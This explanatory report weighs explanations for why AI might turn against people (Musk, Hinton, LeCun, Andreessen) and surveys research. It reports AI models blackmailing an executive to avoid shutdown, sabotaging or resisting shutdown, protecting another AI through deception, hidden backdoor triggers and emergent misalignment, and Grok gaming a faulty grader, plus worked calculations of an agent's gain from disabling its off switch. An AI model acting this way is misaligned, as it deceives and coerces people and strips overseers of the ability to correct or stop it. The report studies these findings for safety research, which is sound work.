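In two further explanations, the people who make an AI are at fault. In the first, they drive it mad by making it state falsehoods or follow contradictory principles. In the second, they bring it up badly, so it never learns to care about people or accept their authority. Elon Musk has defended both explanations, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have said what they think a good upbringing must instil.

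### Falsehood as a cause of madness

Musk set out the first explanation in a November 2025 interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post transcribed, and again in a 2026 interview with Patel. It has four steps:

1. Developers make an AI believe something false, say things it doesn't believe, or accept principles that contradict each other.
2. The AI reasons from these premises to false conclusions.
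3. Some of the conclusions recommend terrible acts, which seem reasonable to the AI.
4. It carries them out.

Musk supported the third step by loosely quoting Voltaire's line that people who believe absurdities can commit atrocities. He told Patel that a "politically correct" AI, by which he means one that says things it doesn't believe, could "go insane and do terrible things". He told Kamath the remedy is an AI that values truth, beauty and curiosity. Valuing truth would keep its premises sound, and curiosity would give it a reason to want people around. He found beauty harder to describe, and said only that you know it when you see it.

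The second step has some support in formal logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose an AI accepts both "the hatch is open" and "the hatch is not open". It can infer "the hatch is open or the crew must die" from the first statement, because an "or" statement is true if either part is. Since the second statement rules out an open hatch, the AI can then infer that the crew must die. But language models don't apply the rules of logic this mechanically. They often contradict themselves, and the result is usually just a poor answer.

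An AI with accurate beliefs could also do terrible things. Patel pointed out that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany made real discoveries, so being rigorous about physics doesn't make someone safe to empower. Musk replied that a person stuck in a system may not believe in it, and said that the Nazis had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. In fact the Gestapo held von Braun for about two weeks in 1944. Whatever he privately believed, he then went back to work on the V-2 missiles that hit London. Concentration camp prisoners built the missiles, and thousands of them died doing it.

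Musk's phrase "truth-seeking" covers both having true beliefs and telling people the truth. Telling the truth would help a great deal with safety, because people could ask an AI what it was planning. But an AI also needs true beliefs to deceive people well. Patel imagined an AI designing a rocket engine that no human could check. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. A test firing can show that the engine works, but not whether the AI told its owners everything it had done.

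The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, welcomed Musk's slogan and hoped Musk would live up to it himself. A reader went too far in commenting that a language model can't adhere to truth because it learns only which words are probable. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the internal activity of some language models separates simple true statements from false ones. A developer might therefore be able to detect some lies, although this wouldn't reveal the model's goals.

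### Two readings of HAL

Musk's main example is HAL 9000, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It knows that the voyage is meant to investigate a signal from an alien monolith, but the two astronauts who are awake do not. After HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship.

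Musk told both interviewers that HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to the monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so HAL concluded that it had to take them there dead. He draws the lesson that nobody should force an AI to lie.

But the HAL he describes isn't mad. Its orders don't contradict each other, because a dead crew satisfies both. HAL has found a solution that the mission planners forgot to exclude, much as the cleaning robot did when it ripped open the couch. HAL would also have had its reason to kill the crew without the lie. If the planners had let it say that it couldn't discuss the voyage, the crew would still have seen the monolith on arrival.

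Arthur C. Clarke's novel fits the idea of madness better. HAL is meant to report accurately but is ordered to conceal the mission, and this conflict causes it to make errors. It then turns violent when it faces disconnection, which it regards as death.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) reads the film the opposite way. HAL is frightening because it stays sane and, like a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded, follows the logic of its mission until that logic requires killing the crew. This is the badly specified objective from the researchers' threat models. The commentary proposes general safeguards against it, including stress tests before deployment, incident reports, liability rules and licences for high-risk models.

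The commentary calls HAL obedient, but HAL refuses Bowman's direct order to open the doors, so it obeys only the absent planners. One of the commentary's real-world parallels is also weak. The military simulations it mentions, in which drones might disable their own communication links, sound like Colonel Hamilton's drone story, which was a thought experiment.

The readings recommend different repairs:

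| Reading | Why HAL kills | What the designers should have changed | Would the crew have been safe without the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | It has to hide the monolith from people it must take there | Tell the whole crew about the mission | Yes |
| Clarke's novel | Concealment causes errors, and the errors lead to a threat of disconnection | Remove the secret, and teach HAL that disconnection isn't death | Probably |
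| Brookings | The mission counts for more than the crew's lives | Make the crew's safety part of the objective, and test HAL on conflicts before launch | Not if the crew got in the way of the mission |
| Instrumental convergence | HAL can't complete its mission once it is disconnected | Add an off switch that HAL can't block, and don't give it sole control of the doors and life support | Not if the crew had another reason to disconnect it |

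An experiment could separate these readings by giving an AI a goal, no secret to keep and an approaching shutdown. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* came close to this in 2025. *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one scenario, in which Claude controlled a fictional company's email and found a message about plans to shut Claude down. It also found evidence of an executive's affair and threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude made such threats in up to 96% of runs.

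Nobody had ordered Claude to lie, so this kind of behaviour can occur without a forced lie. But all the scenarios were simulated, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test.

### Would a curious AI keep people?

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and proposed curiosity as its main safeguard. His argument, with details he added in the interview with Patel, runs as follows:

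1. An AI that wants to understand the universe is curious about everything in it.
2. People are more interesting than what would be there without them. Mars, for example, is mostly rocks.
3. Getting rid of people would gain the AI very little. It could build slightly more robots, but would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.
4. The AI will therefore keep humanity and want to see it prosper.

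Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

The third premise is the strongest. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could work anywhere in the solar system would give up little by leaving the planet alone. But it would have to start on Earth, where it would need land and energy that people use.

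Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed the second premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He noted that many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but their interest does little to help the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the other half. It might also dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations instead. Or it might learn what it wanted to know and move on, as researchers did when they built colonies of contented rats, observed the results, and returned to less pleasant experiments.

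Musk's comparison of people with rocks is also too easy a test. Patel suggested comparing people with whatever else an AI could make from the same atoms, such as a million varieties of robot. Musk answered that extra copies of the same robot add little of interest, but this doesn't address robots that differ from one another.

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the right sense, which is the problem of goal misgeneralisation again. An AI might pass every test of curiosity, exploring jungles and distant moons, because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was left. An AI that judged how interesting things were by their complexity might prefer random noise to people.

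This could happen if a system measured how interesting a text is by the information in each character. Random text made from the 26 letters and the space contains log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character. Claude Shannon, who invented this measure, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English contains about one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Random text would therefore score almost five times as high as ordinary English.

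Real systems have made a similar mistake. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for encountering things they failed to predict, and put them in a maze with a television that showed random images. The agents were drawn to the television, which badly slowed their progress towards the goal. Designers have since found better measures of curiosity, but people had to notice the problem first.

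Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop. Musk doesn't expect to have that option, because he told Patel that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, reports that Musk also told employees that uncontrollable AI was inevitable and that his company therefore had to build it first. Landymore finds this reasoning senseless. It makes some sense if an AI's initial values determine what it does after people lose control, because who builds it first would then matter enormously. But Musk's plan would then have to work the first time, using a goal that nobody knows how to install.

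### What Grok's failures show

Musk had another reason to avoid programming morality. He feared that teaching an AI to be good would also teach it how to be the opposite. This idea is known as the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. Alexander doubted that this would happen. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when Alexander got it to praise a series of historical figures and then asked it to praise Hitler, it refused.

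Two years later, on 8 July 2025, Musk's own chatbot, Grok, attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". According to *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025), xAI removed most of the worst posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. The next day, Musk presented Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world.

The Grok account, quoted in Willison (2025), said that instructions to follow the "tone and context" of the user had led Grok to echo hateful posts from earlier in a thread. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, blamed Musk's attempt to make Grok less politically correct. Both explanations could be right, because xAI said the faulty instructions also told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people.

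The episode fits poorly with Musk's theory that political correctness drives AI mad, because Grok behaved terribly after its makers had tried to make it less politically correct. But it isn't a proper test, because nobody compared a copy of Grok given contradictory principles with one given consistent principles. Musk could also argue, as he did to Kamath, that training on the internet fills an AI with propaganda.

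Grok's July posts don't fit the idea of a bad upbringing very well either. Changing a few lines of instructions stopped the behaviour, whereas someone who had learned cruelty in childhood would take longer to reform. Grok was imitating the people around it and had no plan to harm anyone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded from an earlier Grok scandal that models express what their creators tell them to. The July posts suggest that creators have less control than this, since xAI hadn't told Grok to call itself Hitler, and a company that wants a truthful AI can still write instructions that produce something else.

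### Musk's turn to upbringing

By October 2026 Musk was talking about AI more like a parent. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题*, reports that he told a gathering of Tesla owners in Texas that making a superintelligence was closer to raising it than to writing code. He said he had found questions in Grok's training records whose official answers were wrong. When Grok gave the right answer, the grading program rejected it, so Grok tried other answers until one passed.

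Musk thought Grok's reasoning read as if someone were holding it at gunpoint. *Elon Musk prévient qu'une superintelligence maltraitée pourrait chercher à se venger* (Noude, 2026) quotes him comparing some records of that reasoning to a tortured person going mad. He said a superintelligence might want revenge for such treatment, though GRYOnline.pl's *Musk* describes the warning as half-joking. He made it two days after Anthropic banned users from abusing its models, a policy whose spirit he supported.

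The tone of the records is weak evidence that Grok suffered, because models learn to write from people, including people under pressure. But Musk had found a real fault in the training. A grader that rejects correct answers rewards whatever other answers it accepts. In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, tests with the same fault could lead a model to misbehave well beyond coding. xAI should therefore correct the answers it grades against, whether or not Grok can suffer. The records Musk described also don't show the lasting grievance that revenge would require.

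### Maternal instincts, submission and empathy

Hinton offered a different model of upbringing at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He argued that people couldn't keep a much more intelligent AI submissive because it would find ways around their controls. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave mothers instincts to respond to a crying child, so he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts towards people.

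The comparison usefully separates power from hostility, since a mother could easily harm her baby but normally doesn't want to. However, babies control their mothers only in a narrow sense. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. A society of adults might not accept that arrangement, even from a loving AI. Maternal care is also selective, and a bear protecting her cubs may kill a hiker who walks between her and the cubs.

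An AI might also care about the wrong beings. Rogelberg describes a 2026 study from two University of California campuses in which seven models had a task that would lead to another AI being shut down. All seven took steps to preserve the other AI, including deception and disabling the shutdown. Researchers can't infer affection from this, but a developer who wanted to build an AI that cares would have to make sure it cared about people.

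LeCun replied to Hinton that he had been proposing something similar for years. He wants developers to give AI "submission to humans" and "empathy" as permanent objectives, alongside simpler rules such as not running people over. These would serve the same role in a machine as instincts do in an animal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?* defends the idea with a thought experiment. It argues that people wouldn't let monkeys control them because people have their own drives, but that intelligent creatures whose only purpose was to help monkeys achieve their goals would have no reason to rebel just because they were smarter than the monkeys.

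LeCun's version does include a mechanism. His proposed machine would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible plans, and give each plan a total cost:

total cost = failure at the task + violations of the built-in objectives

It would then carry out the plan with the lowest total. A chatbot has to learn good behaviour from examples, but this machine would check every plan against its rules before acting, and nobody could remove the rules with a clever request.

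The second term is hard to calculate. Engineers can measure the distance between a car and a pedestrian reasonably well, but they have no such measure of empathy. They would probably have to train a program to recognise it, and that program would make mistakes. Suppose it misses only one harmful plan in 10,000. If the machine considers a million harmful plans that would do the task better than any safe plan, the program will miss about 100 of them, and the machine will choose one of those. A more capable machine would consider more plans, so the same program would become less reliable.

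### Evidence that training shapes character

The best evidence for the upbringing explanation comes from experiments in which a small amount of bad training had surprisingly wide effects. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions on ordinary, unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

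In the experiment that discovered emergent misalignment, training GPT-4o on insecure code led to misalignment beyond coding, but the code alone didn't cause this. Another copy was trained on the same code, but in its examples the user asked for flaws to use in a security class, and that copy showed almost no wider misalignment. Each copy seems to have learned from the context what kind of assistant would write such code.

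Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its answers were misaligned about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A company that tested this model without knowing the phrase would have thought its character was good.

What a model learned before the bad training also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but varies a lot between questions. They could partly predict how a model would answer each question after the narrow training from its internal activity beforehand. They also tried different training schedules but found no good way to teach the narrow task equally well with less damage.

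But the damage can be easier to undo than the effects of a person's upbringing. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model's alignment, at least on their tests.

### Stories about good and evil AI

In May 2026 Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail partly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Musk asked on X whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI danger for decades, was therefore to blame, and then added, "Maybe me too". If he was right, the warnings discussed in this report could have contributed to the behaviour they describe.

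In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind Anthropic's claim. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with little practice at acting as an agent. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the AI had a different name, so its good character may have been partly tied to the role of Claude.

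To test this, they trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories reduced misbehaviour, though none was specifically about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have), cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

This doesn't prove that evil stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. More text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and more text about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were much smaller than the best commercial ones, so the size of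 the effect might differ in commercial models.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared several ways of teaching Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well. The table shows its average rate of misbehaviour afterwards across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
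| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of the right action had little effect by themselves, even though they closely resembled the tests. Explaining the reasons for the action worked far better. Examples of the AI advising users were the most efficient, although the AI faced no temptation of its own in them. This result is the strongest support here for the idea that a model can learn something like good character.

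The same research shows that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

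### From good intentions to a method

"Build in care" is a goal that comes with no method for reaching it or checking that developers have succeeded. To use it as a safeguard, developers would need to define care precisely enough to train for it, and character training is a partial answer to that problem. They would also need evidence that the model had learned care itself and not just how to look caring in tests, and the model with the hidden phrase shows why this is hard. That evidence would have to apply to systems much more capable than the ones they had tested, which no experiment on today's models can fully settle.

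Hinton has admitted that he doesn't know how to build maternal instincts into AI. He argues that it must be possible because evolution produced them, and that researchers should work on making AI care about people as well as on making it smarter. This is a good reason to fund research, but evolution had many millions of years and could fail countless times.

LeCun thinks engineers will work out the details of making AI safe as they build it. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet airliner safe, he says, but engineers learned how as they built better engines. The comparison holds as long as early failures are visible and people survive to learn from them. If an AI hid its failures, engineers would lack the information they need.

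When Patel pressed him, Musk conceded that his plan offered only probabilities and said trying was better than not trying. He also proposed checking the model with what he called a debugger, which would trace a mistake or an attempted deception through the model's artificial neurons to the stage of training that caused it. He credited Anthropic with good work on looking inside models. Of the three answers, this comes closest to a way of telling real care from an imitation. Musk compared it to finding a line of ordinary code where the programmer typed one equals sign instead of two. But a programmer can spot that error because they know what the line should do, and nobody yet knows what care for people should look like inside a neural network.

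## The denial that a machine can want anything

Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about which motives an AI should have. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks a machine can't have motives at all. If he is right, AI can't develop a will of its own or turn against people, and the danger comes only from the people who use it.

### Andreessen's argument

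Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error credits something with a property that things of its kind can't have, as when somebody asks what the number seven weighs. His reasoning has four steps:

1. AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own, use and control.
2. It isn't alive, and evolution hasn't prepared it to fight for survival as it has prepared animals.
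3. Only living things have goals.
4. AI therefore has no goals and can't decide to kill anyone.

Andreessen's argument depends on the third step, but he never defends it. He writes that AI doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive", which supports his claim only if a thing must be alive to want anything.

AI does run on code, but the argument's first step assumes that people will keep control of it, which is what the argument is meant to prove. The word "code" also suggests that a programmer wrote down what the system does. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Mounk that modern AI is grown rather than built. When ordinary software misbehaves, its makers can usually trace the fault to a particular piece of code and fix it. A coding model's cheating on its tests, by contrast, comes from training rather than from a line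 that someone wrote.

The third step depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a felt desire, the argument shows only that an AI wouldn't feel a desire to kill people. In Ben Garfinkel's sense of the word, which doesn't involve feelings, AlphaZero has the goal of winning at chess even though it isn't alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply by another venture investor, suggested that Andreessen's sentence deserved a prize for packing so many questionable assumptions into so few words.

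Andreessen also asked people who fear AI for a testable hypothesis, a finding that would falsify it, and a way to know when the danger was near, though he didn't say what finding would falsify his own view. His requests were fair, and some threat models do name findings that would count against them. Researchers have since tested whether AI systems resist shutdown.

### What he has said since

Andreessen has continued to make this argument. In August 2025 he explained why AI is "best understood as code", according to the summary of Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he argues that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. In May he described AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" in Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc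 Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*.

Andreessen's estimate of what AI can do has risen, however. *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he told Joe Rogan that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, had already arrived. A reader in 2023 could take comfort from how little chatbots could do, but Andreessen now has to hold that a machine can match people intellectually and still want nothing.

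*Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that Andreessen, like Anthropic, attributed Claude's use of blackmail in Anthropic's tests to writing about dangerous AI in the training data, and that he blamed the people who predict doom. He advised against building a killer AI and, as a second step, against training it on data that tells it to be one.

This account is hard to reconcile with the essay because it describes how a system that isn't alive could learn to threaten people although its makers never intended it to. It includes a trigger, a warning sign and a safeguard. Andreessen could answer that the model only imitates characters who have goals, but an executive whose affair the model threatens to reveal would be in the same trouble whether the model had goals or only imitated them.

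### The premise it shares with the awakening story

Before making his argument, Andreessen cites Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. He rejects these stories but accepts their assumption that a machine can be dangerous only if it has a mind with its own motives.

| | Does the danger require a mind with motives of its own? | Will AI have one? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awakening story | Yes | Yes | AI will turn on people |
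| Andreessen | Yes | No | The fear is a category error |
| Research threat models | No | They don't need an answer | The danger depends on objectives, training and capability |

Even if Andreessen refutes the awakening story, the threat models are unaffected. The dust robot would still rip open the couch, and a more capable version would still have a reason to avoid being switched off. Nobody thinks a virus wants anything, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are even alive, but smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century.

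### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel answered the essay in June 2023 with *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He wrote that calling AI harmless because it is only mathematics and code is like calling tigers harmless because they are only biochemical reactions. Any intelligence that people build, he argued, will consist of mathematics and code. The description therefore fits dangerous systems as well as safe ones.

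Patel also denied that people always control what they build. The engineers at Chernobyl didn't want a meltdown, and Robert Morris didn't want his worm to bring down the internet. These cases are evidence against the "controlled" part of Andreessen's first step, but not against his claim that AI has no goals. A reactor has no goals either, and someone who thinks of AI as a tool can accept that tools cause accidents.

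Patel's best argument starts from the promises in Andreessen's essay that AI will tutor every child, advise generals on strategy and help to cure all diseases. Patel asked how a system could do all this without developing something like a mind, and why anyone should expect to control it completely. The argument doesn't depend on machines having minds, which Andreessen could deny. An AI that advises a general has to prefer some moves to others because of where they lead, so it is goal-directed whether or not it has a mind.

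### A better case for treating AI as a tool

A more careful defender of the tool view would stop relying on the word "alive". They could accept that AI systems have goals in the thin sense, and argue that people assign, limit and end those goals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a version of this defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A capable system has no power over anything until people give it access. A company will want to see an AI do well in less important jobs before letting it run a factory. An AI that took an order for paperclips so literally that it seized other people's steel would fail in those earlier jobs. Garfinkel makes a similar point about the dust robot, which nobody would buy.

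This argument is good for clumsy systems but weaker for one that behaves well in small jobs because it expects to get larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that other defences, such as monitoring and limits on access, don't depend on the system's good intentions. They and the safety researchers disagree about whether those defences would hold against a much more capable system.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task. One system might design a bridge, another might check the design, and both would then stop. Neither would gain much from power because neither has goals beyond the bridge.

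Companies have a commercial incentive to build AI systems that act for themselves. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that such systems would displace those that only advise, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. Products on sale in 2026 support his argument. *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* mentions OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can work alone for more than 24 hours with a feature called "goal".

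### Acemoglu's complaint about humanlike machines

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, is much keener on regulation than Andreessen but agrees with him about catastrophe. In a 2023 interview with the Richmond Fed's magazine, quoted by the blog himaginary (2023), he said he wasn't worried about artificial general intelligence taking over humanity, and that arguments about it "really confuse the debate". He thought science fiction had conditioned people to imagine machines becoming humanlike.

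Acemoglu (2024), in *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, added that the fixation on "anthropomorphized AI" is partly hype, which attracts talent and investment to the industry by making superintelligence seem imminent. He wants people to ask who has power and control over the technology. By August 2026, he was also arguing that social media rewards people for escalating every argument, including the one about AI (Fortune, 2026).

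His complaint fits several popular explanations, such as an AI that despises its makers or wants revenge for its training. It doesn't fit the researchers' threat models, which don't require a machine to have human feelings. It is also anthropomorphic to assume that a machine is safe unless it resembles a person. The point about hype doesn't show that a warning is false, since a warning can be both profitable and true. Andreessen, whose own firm invests in AI companies, makes the same mistake when he dismisses safety researchers as "paid to be doomers".

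Acemoglu has a stronger argument about power. If a government orders a perfectly obedient AI to read every citizen's messages, the AI is aligned with the people in charge, so threat models about loss of control don't cover the case. But someone can worry about both this kind of abuse and loss of control. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to a 2021 article by Acemoglu, argues that work on short-term and long-term alignment is naturally compatible. A reliable way to stop an AI system would help with a faulty product today and a more dangerous one later, though Acemoglu could still ask who should have the power to use it.

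### "We can just turn it off"

People who think of AI as a tool often add that its owners can always turn it off. As early as 1951, Alan Turing suggested in a BBC talk that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought we would still feel humbled.

Shutting down a misbehaving AI requires someone who notices the problem, is willing to stop the machine, and has a switch that works. People are less willing to stop a system they depend on. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A government that only suspected its AI of misbehaving might hesitate to cause a similar outage on purpose.

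The off switch may fail if the machine has a reason to disable it. Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. There is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down before it finishes, and disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.05 because of the time and effort required.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

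The machine does better by disabling the switch, even though the calculation gives no value to survival. Unlike Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which could block its switch without losing anything, this machine has to give up some value to do so. It will give up as much as 0.20, which is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task.

Designers can therefore make a machine leave its switch alone by raising the penalty for tampering above that limit. Joe Carlsmith made a broader version of the point in a conversation with Patel. He said that an AI will often get more of what it wants if it controls everything than if it remains someone else's instrument. But if power is widely distributed and training has given the AI some inhibitions, it also has to weigh its chance of success and how good its alternatives are.

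Another approach is to reward the machine for being shut down. With a reward of 0.80, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.96, slightly more than 0.95. But if the machine has a harder task, which it expects to finish only 70% of the time even without interruption, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.72. Getting itself shut down at once is worth 0.80, so it would do best to misbehave until somebody turned it off.

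### The Off-Switch Game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for a way to give a machine an incentive to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot deciding whether to take an action. Its goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure whether the person would like the result. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

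Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is and always chooses correctly.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot gains 4 by deferring instead of acting. That gain comes from the person's knowledge, so disabling the switch would lose useful information.

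The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.1 = 5. At 40% it is worth only 2, the same as acting. The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain from deferring if the person never errs | If the person errs 10% of the time | If the person errs 40% of the time |
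|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −4 |

In all these cases, the gain is 10 × (1 − *q* − *e*), where *q* is the robot's confidence, at least 50%, and *e* is the person's error rate. Since 1 − *q* is the robot's own chance of being wrong, the robot should defer only when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

This is reassuring when the robot knows less than the person. But an overconfident robot will ignore the switch when the person most needs it. Ryan Carey made a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), showing that a robot programmed with mistaken beliefs about what people want could have no reason to obey.

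The game also assumes that the robot cares about the person's payoffs, which the dust robot doesn't. It can't learn how much dust is left from its owner's disapproval, so it has nothing to learn by deferring. If developers could build the robot in the game, it would be safe because it had the right kind of goal, whereas Andreessen expects machines to be safe because they have no goals.

### Experiments on shutdown

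These calculations describe ideal planners, and a trained language model may not behave like one. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a direct test. Models were working through simple mathematics problems when they learned that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it.

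That July, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed the resistance to unclear instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown did, the models stopped resisting. The models' written reasoning was about finishing the problems and didn't mention survival.

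Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance, but some models still resisted. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to comply when the instruction was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This was surprising because companies generally train models to give the system prompt more authority.

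In February 2026 Palisade reported a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog. The robot was on patrol when the model saw a person press a shutdown button. The model prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for such results:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
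|---|---|---|---|
| Survival motive | Resistance even when the model has nothing left to finish | In Palisade's first analysis, resistance varied with how far the prompt suggested self-preservation | Models usually wrote about the task |
| Wording of the task | Compliance once the priority is clear | Resistance disappeared in the Google DeepMind test | Some models resisted explicit instructions in the larger study |
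| Training habits | Resistance in models that earned reward for getting past obstacles | Models from different developers varied widely | Outsiders can't see enough of the training to check |

Palisade moved some way towards the second and third explanations. It first called its large study *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, but renamed the 2026 version *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Training habits seem the most likely explanation for the resistance that remains once the wording is clear. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing problems, so it could strengthen a habit of removing obstacles. Such a habit doesn't require the model to calculate that staying on would help it.

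Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments are the best evidence for a survival motive. In some versions, the model learned that its replacement would pursue the same goal, so the goal didn't depend on the model's survival. Several models still used blackmail. But they may have been acting out stories about AI, as Anthropic later suggested, or may not have trusted the replacement to do the job. A survival motive also doesn't explain the University of California study in which models protected another AI from shutdown.

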